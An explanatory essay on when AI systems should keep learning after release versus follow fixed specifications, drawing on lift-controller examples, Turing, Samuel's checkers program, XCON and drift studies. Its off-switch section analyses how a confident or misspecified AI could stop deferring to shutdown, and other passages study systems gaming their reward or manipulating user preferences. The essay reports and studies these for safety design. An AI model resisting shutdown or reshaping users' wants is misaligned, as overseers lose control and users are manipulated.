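# Choosing between AI systems that keep learning and AI systems with fixed specifications

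## Learning systems, fixed specifications and the kinds between them

An AI system can get its behaviour from rules that people write, or from a learning procedure that sets the behaviour from data or experience. The second kind is a learning system. A fixed specification is a written statement of what a system should do, or of the goal it should serve. The system's makers set it before release, when the system starts to serve real users, and nothing that happens in operation changes it.

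Many AI systems combine learning with fixed specifications, though people often speak of the two as rivals. In some, a person writes down the goal and the system learns the behaviour. Others learn for months and then stop on the day of release. Designers can therefore choose among several designs, which differ mainly in when the learning happens and who checks the result.

### Four ways to run a group of lifts

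In an imaginary office building with twenty floors and six lifts, someone on the ninth floor presses the down button, and a controller has to choose which lift to send.

An engineer can write the controller as a list of rules. For example, the controller sends the nearest car already coming down towards the ninth floor or, if there is none, the nearest empty car. Between 8.00 and 9.30 on weekdays, it returns every empty car to the ground floor. These rules are a fixed specification of behaviour, and anyone who reads them and knows where the cars are can work out which one will come. If the company on the fourteenth floor moves its starting time to 10.00, the empty cars will still return to the ground floor from 8.00 until the engineer edits the rule.

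Instead of writing rules, the engineer can also train a neural network, which is in essence a very long formula. Its inputs are numbers representing the position and direction of each lift car, the buttons that passengers have pressed and the time of day. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a score for each car, and the controller sends the car with the highest score. The multipliers are called weights. They start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the output is useful. The engineer could simulate thousands of working days and, after each one, change the weights in whatever direction would have shortened the waits. Once the waits stop falling, the engineer ends the training, tests the network and installs it as a frozen model, meaning that its weights stay fixed.

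Nobody can read weights the way they read rules. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and adds that even a specialist would struggle to reconstruct from such numbers what sort of model they belong to. A frozen model does still react to its surroundings. It sends different cars at noon and at six o'clock, because the inputs differ. But it cannot treat the same inputs differently in June because of what happened in May. (Language models usually add an element of chance, so the same question can bring different answers on different days. The weights stay the same, and so do the odds.)

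Periodic retraining uses a frozen model but replaces it on a schedule. The elevator controller logs every call and every wait, and each quarter the engineer trains a new network on the logs, tests it against the old one and swaps it in overnight. The controller doesn't adjust to the fourteenth floor's new hours until the next swap, which may be almost three months away, but the engineer tests every version before it carries passengers.

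With continual learning, the lift controller adjusts its own weights every night, or after every journey, using the waiting times it has just recorded, and keeps the changes without an engineer stepping in. It might adapt to the new hours within days. By June, though, its weights are no longer the ones that passed the tests in January, and unless somebody has kept testing, nobody has checked them.

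Each lasting change of this sort is an update. Updates can also happen outside the weights. For example, the controller could change its later behaviour by adding a line about the fourteenth floor's hours to a text file that it reads before every assignment.

### Three questions that people run together

The usual reason for making a system learn is that its builders can't write good enough rules, which may well be true for lifts serving twenty floors. That is a reason to train a network, but not to let it keep learning after training. In a building whose tenants never change, a frozen network might run the lifts perfectly well for years.

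Whether a system should keep learning after release depends on its environment, particularly on drift, which is change over time in the inputs the system meets or in the right response to them. A designer has to compare the speed of the drift with the speed at which engineers can train, test and install a replacement. Periodic retraining causes some confusion about whether a system keeps learning, because the answer can differ between a service and the individual model it uses. If a lift's control network is periodically replaced with a retrained one, the lift service improves from year to year, but each network learns nothing between its installation and its removal.

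Learning systems also differ in whether they learn their behaviour or their goal. In the example so far, the network learned which car to send, but the engineer set the goal before training began. She wrote it as a formula, such as the average wait plus a penalty for every wait above ninety seconds. That formula is also a fixed specification, and it can stay the same even if the controller's weights change every night.

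She might doubt, however, that average waiting time is what passengers care about, and let the system infer the goal from ratings, complaints, or how often people give up and take the stairs. Chatbot developers do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer they prefer. Transformer points out that this training happens in large steps before release. A user who praises a chatbot mid-conversation does not change its weights. Such a model has learned part of its goal from people but has frozen weights, whereas the lift controller has a written goal and weights that keep changing.

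Keeping these questions separate matters most when a system keeps learning its goal while in use, because each update then also changes the standard for judging it. A controller that learns from complaints could come to favor the floor that complains most, yet count as improving by its own measure.

### What counts as continual learning, and how much of it

A system is a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates from its own experience during deployment. This is close to a yes-or-no question. How effective a continual learner it is depends on how often it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities from the updates, and whether it keeps the abilities it already had. A lift controller might update after every journey and still take a year to learn that a canteen has opened on the third floor. Another might learn this in two days but get worse at handling the Monday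 morning rush.

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of old abilities when it is trained on new material. People also forget things, and we still say they keep learning. Keeping old abilities is therefore a measure of how well a system learns in use, and a system that loses them is still a continual learner, though a poor one.

The other marks also come in degrees. A system may learn from nearly everything it meets or from a small sample, in frequent small batches or rare large ones. Persistence varies too. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and within a long session it can use an early mistake to improve its later work. That improvement is lost when the session ends, and the model itself is unchanged. Improvement within a session that covers months of work is already a weak form of continual learning, and a change to the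 weights that lasts indefinitely is a strong form.

Some writers define learning more narrowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only changes to the weights, not stored memories or retrieved documents, because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference in repair is important, but the wider definition is still safer for a designer, since a memory file that grows for six months can also produce a system whose behaviour nobody tested.

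The definition excludes some systems that seem to fit it. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities published a preprint describing a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that each session began again from the original weights and that no independent replication had turned up. The definition excludes this model because the experiment took place outside ordinary use and the gains did not accumulate across sessions.

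### How developers handle language models now

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, mostly go through a cycle that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. In its invented example, developers train a coding assistant on code up to some cutoff date, fix its weights, test its abilities and safety, and release it. People use it for months while its weights stay the same. The developers then collect feedback and train, test and release a second version. This is periodic retraining, in the terms of the lift example.

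Testing a model for dangerous abilities depends on the model being frozen, which is easy to overlook. When a company's own staff or a government institute runs these tests, the results apply to the public version because it is the same model, and they remain valid until the next version is released. The Initiative cautions that companies disclose little about how often they update the models they serve, so outsiders largely have to trust that the tested and public versions are the same.

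The way people use a system does affect later versions. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. This creates a feedback loop in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, with a round of training and testing in each cycle. The cycles are slow because retraining is expensive. According to Transformer, developers who want to add new material without losing the old generally have to train on both, and simply adjusting the weights on each new conversation tends to damage the model's existing abilities.

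Little had changed by late 2026. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October, still describes released language models as "largely static", with a fixed date at which their knowledge ends. The researchers had some reason to stress the problem, since they were presenting a remedy, but their description agrees with the others. The remedy is a scheduled offline phase in which a model moves what it has recently taken in from short-term memory into lasting weights, then trains on practice material it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the experiments used small open models of 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and that Google gave no indication of whether or when it would use the method in a product.

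Products have had lasting memory for some time. ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024, and at first it stored little beyond what users explicitly asked it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats without such a request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it. None of this changes the model's weights. The memory is stored outside the network, and the system gives the model parts of it along with the user's question.

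Anthropic offers something similar to businesses that build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as files that developers can export and manage. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from May 2026, announced a scheduled process that checks past sessions for recurring mistakes and rewrites the memory accordingly. The developer chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for a person to review them. Programmers who use coding agents often keep a simpler version, a text file of instructions and lessons that the agent loads at the start of each session and may add to. On the wider definition, all of these are early, limited forms of continual learning built around a frozen model.

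Changing the weights from live use is rarer, though companies do it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor did this with its Composer model. The company released a version of the model, gathered billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's work with it, and converted their reactions into rewards. It then adjusted all the weights so that the model would earn more reward, tested the new version, and released it if nothing had become significantly worse. One round took about five hours. Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

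Composer is hard to classify. Each version was a frozen model that had passed its tests, so the arrangement could be called periodic retraining with a very short period. But the system learned from its own use and kept what it learned, and a programmer working a full day could use two or three versions without noticing. The tests also had to fit within the five-hour cycle, which rules out reviews that take outside experts weeks.

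Other firms sell similar tools. The start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own applications and automatically retrain it on the feedback. Its clients include the legal AI company Harvey and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Inc. Russia. Trajectory's founders insist that a person keeps control of the training.

### The order of the decisions

It helps to make these decisions in order, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. The designer first asks whether anyone can specify the behaviour in advance or, failing that, the goal. For one lift in a three-storey building, the designer probably needs to ask nothing more. If the system has to learn, the designer then asks whether its surroundings will change enough after release to make a frozen model inadequate and, if so, which part of the system should learn and how often.

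The designer has to do this before judging how much predictability the choice sacrifices and how learning during use is likely to go wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener long ago contrasted rigid machines with learning ones in terms of predictability. Competition puts pressure on all these decisions and can make continual learning look unavoidable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias also argues that society cannot realistically give up learning machines. The designer should test the claim that continual learning is necessary before acting on it. If the claim holds up, somebody still has to approve a system that will keep changing after approval, and then supervise it.

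## Can the behaviour or the goal be written down in advance?

Builders who can't write good enough rules may lack the time, or they may not know what the rules are. These two difficulties lead to different designs. Both appear in a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, which proposed the imitation game. In the game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and has to tell which is which. Turing (1950) also estimated how much work it would take to write the computer's program by hand.

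### Turing's sum and the child machine

Turing guessed that a program could play the imitation game well with about a billion binary digits of storage, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at his speed could finish the job in fifty years. Working every day, they would write 21.9 million digits a year, or 1.095 billion in fifty years, so his estimate is right if, as he added, nothing goes "into the wastepaper basket". At 250 working days a year, they would need about sixty-seven years.

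The sum covers only the writing. It leaves out the time for finding mistakes and, more seriously, for working out what to write. The size is also a guess, and probably a low one. The model in the Illinois preprint has 27 billion weights, and if each takes sixteen binary digits, a common format, Turing's sixty workers would need nearly 20,000 years to write them out. (The comparison is loose, because a weight is not an instruction and a smaller network might do the same work.)

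Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write the simpler mind of a child and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The programmer would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause does not have to make changes at random.

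Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. Turing saw that each reward or punishment conveys very little information, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language as well. He had taught a few things to a small machine of this kind, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, so his proposal moves much of the labour from programming to teaching.

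A system that keeps learning still has a fixed part. Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation can change if those rules describe completely how it will react. He answered that the rules that change are lesser ones that hold only temporarily, while the rules for learning stay the same, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. So someone still has to write the learning procedure.

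### What Samuel wrote and what his program learned

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, divided a task in this way and measured the result. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes his program for playing checkers (draughts). Samuel wrote the rules of the game into the program, along with a procedure for looking several moves ahead on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. The program then scored the positions at the end of those moves to compare them. The score always included the difference in pieces between the two sides, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel also listed 38 other measures of a position, such as mobility and control of the centre.

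The program learned which 16 of the 38 measures to use, how much weight to give each, and whether each should count for or against a player. It scored the current position, looked several moves ahead, and compared that score with the one it obtained there. If the later score was higher, the first had been too low, and the program gave more weight to the measures that had counted in the position's favour. In practice games, one copy of the program adjusted its weights after every move and played against a copy that kept its weights for the whole game. When the adjusting copy won, the other copy took over its weights. When the adjusting copy had lost three times, the program set that copy's largest weight to zero because it was presumably stuck.

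Samuel says in his summary that eight or ten hours of machine time are enough for the program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. In the games he describes, though, the program played extremely badly for the first seven. Fairly good amateurs who played it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games found it "tricky but beatable". After twenty-eight games it seemed close to being a better-than-average player, but it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

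A program can therefore surpass its author within a day and remain well short of an expert. Designers can learn from how Samuel chose what to leave for the program to learn. He knew the rules of checkers exactly, so he wrote them down. He knew roughly what matters in a position, so he supplied a long list of overlapping measures and let the program work out which were useful. Strong players also used concepts that he tried and failed to define. These never entered the program, because he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own measures. More programmers would not have helped, because the difficulty was a lack of knowledge.

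Another version of the program shows why the learning had to generalise. It stored the positions it had met, with their scores, and looked them up later. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played good openings but was only a better-than-average novice overall. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve noticeably in the middle of the game.

### The upkeep of XCON

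The labour problem looks different when somebody knows the rules. In the late 1970s, customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, chose components for their machines from a long list, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which held up production. To do this checking, John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program turned a customer's order into diagrams for assembling the computer. It had 772 rules in June 1980. The company renamed it XCON.

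XCON was a commercial success. According to Middlesex University's lecture note *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year.

Keeping it correct was harder. Polit, who worked at the company, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that its first maintenance group was mostly engineers who knew little about AI and had never used the language McDermott's team had used for the rules. They needed about a year, and much help from the university, to take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. The company set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this kind of work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

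By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of the rules changed each year. That is about 3,100 rules, four times as many as the whole program had in 1980. They judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change, and the company was rewriting it in a new language designed to make changes easier. Wright (1993), describing a similar program, called this upkeep XCON's most serious drawback and cited the company's own estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed every year.

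Learning would not obviously have served the company better than XCON's rules did. Most of the rule changes came from changes in the products themselves, a case of drift. A network trained on past orders would have had no data on a disk drive announced on Monday, whereas an engineer who had read the drive's manual could write its rule that afternoon. A designer should estimate the work a rule base will need from its yearly changes, since the first version of XCON took little work compared with what followed.

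### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claims that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin".

His explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as though the amount available to them were constant. On that assumption, the natural way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge of the problem, and this often works within one research project. A few years later, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human insight.

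Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which he says dismayed researchers who had spent years programming human understanding of the game. He also argues that the contents of minds are so complex that people should stop trying to write them down, and should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such complexity for itself. This is close to Turing's child machine, but with much more computation for learning.

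A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*. He accepted that Sutton had many good examples but disputed what they showed. According to Bailey's (2019) summary in *The Wrong Classroom*, Brooks argued that search and learning succeeded only because people designed them ingeniously, so none of the examples shows pure search or pure learning. Brooks pointed to convolutional networks, then the leading design for recognising images. Their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. A network without that assumption would have to learn it from many more examples.

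This objection is fair but weaker than it seems, because Sutton can accept, and even recommend, that people design learning methods. He objects to building in knowledge about the particular problem, such as the value of a passed pawn in chess. An assumption about moving objects falls somewhere between designing a learning method and building in knowledge of a particular problem, and most of the disagreement is about how many such assumptions a system needs.

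Another criticism, made in TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), is that Sutton treats human help as an obstacle, as if the purpose of AI were to create a problem-solver from nothing and the problems hardly mattered. A company with a product due next spring has no reason to hold back what its engineers know. Sutton admits that such knowledge helps in the short term, and that may be all the company needs. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong agrees that the combination of computation and general methods "keeps winning", but asks for which kinds of problem this is true and what tools people should design for the rest.

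The success of large language models since 2019 has strengthened Sutton's case for tasks where examples are plentiful and mistakes are tolerable, but leaves it open for tasks with few examples or no room for error. His chess example is also less clear-cut, because IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching but scored positions largely with measures its engineers had chosen by hand, much as Samuel had done. Nothing in Sutton's history of the field implies that a system must keep learning once people are using it.

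### Where people should still write the rules

The lift controller from the imaginary office building could learn which car to send, but nobody should let it learn whether a car may move with its doors open. Lifts have an interlock for this, a circuit that keeps the motor from running unless the doors are shut. The rule fits in one line, everyone agrees on it, and a single exception could kill someone. Turing remarked that learned processes do not give a hundred per cent certainty of result. An interlock works whatever the network's weights are, so the engineer can retrain the network without proving again that the doors are safe.

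Some tasks can be solved by an algorithm that has been proven correct. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, always finds the shortest route on a road map whose distances are known. A trained network could at best match it, and would probably do worse on some unusual map without anyone noticing. Learning may still help with the inputs, such as by predicting how long each road will take to drive at six o'clock. The same split between a fixed algorithm and learned inputs suits payroll, sorting and encryption.

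Legal limits can also be written down in advance. If the law caps the interest on a loan, a court will ask whether the loan in question exceeded the cap, and the lender gains little by showing that its system stays below the cap 99.8% of the time. A written check can refuse every loan above the limit. The lender can also show the check to an inspector and update it by editing one number when parliament changes the cap.

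These rules work because they refer to things that a machine can measure directly, such as whether a circuit is closed or what rate a contract states. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a good fixed rule for a car. "Do not hit pedestrians" requires the car to recognise a pedestrian first, and nobody has managed to write out what pedestrians look like in rain, in wheelchairs or behind a parked van. A designer can write such a rule by hand, but the detector that triggers it has to learn, so the rule is only as reliable as the detector. Designers should therefore check each word of a safety rule to see where the machine will get the facts it needs.

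Even a measurable rule can leave gaps. Turing mentioned a driver who has one rule for a red light and another for a green light, then meets a faulty signal that shows both. The driver can decide to stop, but stopping may cause further difficulty. If new exceptions appear during a few weeks of trial use as fast as engineers can add rules for the old ones, writing rules by hand is probably the wrong method for that part of the system.

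### When the written goal is wrong

Samuel's program learned how to play, but he told it what counted as playing well. The piece advantage had to carry a plus sign. If a programmer reversed the sign, Samuel noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away. (He later turned this thought, that a machine's aims come from its programmer, against Norbert Wiener.)

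In a footnote, Samuel described a subtler failure. The program improved by making its score for the current position agree with its score several moves later. It could have achieved perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes, but that score would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel prevented this by making the program always include the piece advantage in its score.

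The lift engineer's formula, which penalises every wait above ninety seconds, has a fault of this kind. Suppose each second of waiting adds one point and the penalty adds 100. A woman on the nineteenth floor has been waiting for 95 seconds and a man on the fourth for 70. If the only free car goes to her first, she boards at 115 seconds and he boards at 110, so the total is 225 points plus two penalties, or 425. If it goes to him first, he boards at 85 seconds and she boards at 140, so the total is 225 points plus one penalty, or 325. She has already incurred the penalty, so the controller gets a lower total by fetching someone who hasn't. In a busy hour there may always be another such person, and she could wait until the rush ends.

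The network can learn to ignore anyone who has waited too long, a rule no engineer would have written, because doing so lowers the score. A better training method would find that rule sooner. The engineer can fix this fault by making the penalty grow with each extra second, but others are likely to follow. Patching a goal this way resembles maintaining XCON, except that XCON's bad rules were written out where an engineer could read them.

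Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that giving a machine a fixed goal is a mistake, because people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. He proposes that the machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that it should learn them from human behaviour.

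Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had already expressed this mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The paper describes a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore gains by watching and asking, and the person gains by teaching. She may do better to demonstrate a task in an exaggerated way than to do it as she would alone.

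For years researchers could solve such games only in very simple settings. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10 to the power of 400 possible goals. With its help, people needed fewer actions to finish a building. This is real progress, but a house made of blocks is far easier to define than what a hospital or a family wants.

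### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same team, applies the 2016 paper's idea to a machine that a person may want to stop. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and let the person decide.

Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping is worth 0. If a person who can switch the machine off knows the action's true value, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20. Deferring to her therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off, even though nobody programmed it to obey.

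Suppose an action has an unknown value U and stopping has value 0. Deferring to a person who knows U and chooses well yields the larger of U and 0. On average, this is never worse than always acting or always stopping, and it is better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good result and a bad one.

The advantage shrinks, however, as the machine's uncertainty does. With the same two values and a rising probability that the action is good, the expected values are:

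| Probability that the action is good | Act | Stop | Defer | Gain over the best other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the machine is certain, it gains nothing by asking, so any drawback to asking makes it better to act alone. If asking loses the machine one point, because it takes time or annoys people, the machine does better to act alone once the probability rises above 0.95.

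### Objections to the uncertain machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls one consequence the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because the person has information it lacks. Once it has learned everything it can from people, this reason disappears, and it will pursue its best estimate of their wishes even if they object. This can happen while the machine is still uncertain. Suppose the probability stays at 0.6 but the person knows no more than the machine does. Her decision then gives the machine no information about whether the action is good, and deferring to her is worth no more than the 0 it gets by stopping.

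This does no harm if the machine has learned people's wishes correctly, since it would then stop whenever stopping was best. But people cannot tell from the machine's confidence whether it has learned them correctly.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which programmers had made a mistake in the set of goals that the machine considers possible, and showed that such mistakes can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. If the programmer in the example above leaves out the −20 case, the machine considers only goals on which the action is worth +10 or +4. It then calculates that acting is worth at least 4, so it treats a person who presses the switch as mistaken. More observation will not correct this, because evidence cannot raise the probability of a goal that was never on the list.

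Making the list very broad reduces the risk, but somebody still has to write the list and the rule for reading human behaviour as evidence. Carey recommends making obedience to a shutdown command depend on something much smaller, such as one verified module, so that it survives errors elsewhere. In effect, he is asking for an interlock like the one on a lift's doors, because even a machine that learns its goal needs a hand-written stop.

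The person in the off-switch game can also make mistakes. Suppose she judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the machine puts the probability that the action is good at 0.6, deferring to her is worth 6 − 14e, which beats stopping as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. At 0.9, deferring is the best choice only if she errs less than about 18% of the time, and at 0.99, less than about 2%. A confident machine therefore has little reason to defer to an ordinary, fallible supervisor, even when its confidence comes from a mistaken model.

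Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Anca Dragan showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows every order literally. But the robot does worse when its model omits something the person cares about. They suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. This seems right when the stakes are small. There is a good case for always obeying an order to stop, though, because a needless pause usually does much less harm than a mistaken machine could.

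All of this assumes that there is a settled preference to be learned. Micah Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues drop the assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They describe a mathematical model in which a person's preferences change over time and the machine's own actions help to change them. A news app makes a simple case. Today a reader would rate a feed of furious arguments at −5, but after six months of using it she would rate it at +8. A system that learns from her later ratings has a reason to make her into the person who gives them. It may count this as learning her goal, when it has partly created the goal. (Systems that learn to please their users in live service face a milder version of the same temptation.)

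Siding with either of the two readers creates a problem. If the app always follows her present preferences, it may never introduce her to chamber music, which she would have come to love and been glad to discover. If it follows her later ones, it is free to manipulate her. Carroll and his colleagues compared eight ways of defining such a system's goal and found that each either allowed influence people would not want or made the system too cautious to be of much use. Having the system consider only the near future helps somewhat, because it then gains nothing from slowly changing people's tastes, but this also rules out help whose benefits come late, such as teaching someone the piano.

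A designer can still write down some limits on influence, such as forbidding the news app to train on ratings from readers whose tastes shifted sharply after they joined. Such a rule will be crude and will exclude ratings from some readers who changed their minds for good reasons. But people can read the rule and argue about it before release, which they cannot do with a preference that the app has already changed.

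## Does the system need to keep learning after release?

A frozen network can work for years where little changes, such as in an office building whose tenants never move. Elsewhere, the surroundings change, opponents react to the system, or nobody is near enough to correct it. Users and sites also differ, and some knowledge exists only where the system works. These are good reasons for something to change after release, but weaker reasons for the system to change itself, because periodic retraining may be enough.

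### Drift and the value of old data

Vehicle repair data drifts as new models arrive, old ones age and mechanics change how they work. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) describes a network, trained on records from 2013 to 2020, that predicts how long a repair will take. Its accuracy on repairs from May to August 2021 was 19.55%, which rose to 34.08% after further training on records from January to April 2021. The paper calls this online learning, but the proposed updates are quarterly or half-yearly, which makes it periodic retraining.

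Some processes need much more frequent retraining. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that retraining a quality-prediction model every 100 batches helped only slightly. Retraining it every five batches removed about 80% of the out-of-range predictions, both after sudden shifts and during gradual drift. An engineer who had tried only the slower schedule might have decided that retraining was useless for this process.

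The engineer also has to choose how much history to learn from. Suppose the lift controller estimates how long passengers take to board by averaging its last w observations. The boarding time varies at random from stop to stop, with a standard deviation σ of 1 second. It also lengthens by δ = 0.01 seconds a stop as the morning rush builds up.

A longer average cancels more of the random variation, which contributes σ²/w to the squared error. But the observations are on average about w/2 stops old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about δw/2. Together these give:

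expected squared error ≈ σ²/w + (δw/2)²

| Observations averaged (w) | Error from random variation | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 400 | 0.003 | 4.000 | 4.003 |

The total is lowest where its slope, −σ²/w² + δ²w/2, equals zero. That happens at w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3), which here is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27.

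If boarding times stayed the same, δ would be zero, there would be no lag, and every extra observation would improve the estimate, however old it was. In a changing building, old observations describe conditions that no longer hold, and once the memory exceeds about 27 observations, the added lag outweighs the reduction in random error. Slower drift justifies a longer memory, but not proportionally longer. When drift is ten times slower, with δ at 0.001, the best w is about 126, which is less than five times as long.

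A frozen estimate, by contrast, lags further behind for as long as the drift continues. With a drift of 0.01 seconds per stop, it would be off by ten seconds after 1,000 stops. However, if boarding times lengthen in the same way every morning, a network that takes the time of day as an input can learn the pattern before release and stay frozen. Designers should look for such repeating changes before they conclude that a system must keep learning.

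The formula also assumes steady movement. After a sudden change, all the earlier data may be misleading, and the engineer has to decide how much new data to collect before retraining. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared several waiting periods on motion-capture recordings. With kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves, the average squared error was 8.8 after waiting for 128 new observations and 12.5 after waiting for 2,048. With a model built from decision trees, the longer wait was better, with an error of 10.6 against 16.2. Incremental updating did worst with both models, with errors of 18.2 and 37.6 respectively. The paper's own method, which tests whether enough new data has arrived, beat all the fixed waits, with errors of 8.0 and 9.6. Because the best fixed wait depended on the model, a designer can't assume that a waiting period that suits one system will suit another,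 even on the same data.

### Opponents who adapt

Criminals react to the software that predicts them, unlike worn bearings or new car models. When a filter blocks a spammer's messages, he will misspell the offending word, and if that works he will keep doing it. The speed of drift therefore depends partly on how well the filter works, so drift measured before release may be far slower than drift afterward.

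Malware authors change their programs for the same reason. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes a simple way to measure how much retraining helps against them. The researchers divide a malware family's samples into batches. They train one classifier on only the first batch and test it on every batch, then train a new classifier for each batch and compare the accuracies. A designer with a few years of dated samples can run this comparison before release.

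New data can make a fraud detector worse, even though fraud detection seems to be an obvious case where systems need fast updates. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) compares a frozen detector with updated versions on industrial data. The comparison uses recall, the share of fraud that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Even a carefully tuned update, a single small round of extra training, lowered recall by 7.69 percentage points at the same precision. Full retraining lowered precision by 41.73 points at the same recall.

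The researchers blame selection bias, meaning the training examples were not a fair sample of the cases the detector had to judge. For instance, a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether the customer was honest. Every training example carried the same bias, so no choice of training settings could correct it. The researchers left the detector unchanged and added removable rules on top of it, written with the help of a language model. The effect on recall ranged from a loss of 0.28 points to a gain of 3.88, depending on the set-up. On a second data set without the bias, the rules had no such advantage over ordinary retraining.

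A fast-moving opponent is therefore a good reason to have a system that can be changed quickly, but the changes don't have to come from learning. A person can write a rule before there are examples to learn from, as with XCON's new disk drives. This matters in fraud because each example means someone has already been defrauded.

### Distance, local differences and knowledge found on the job

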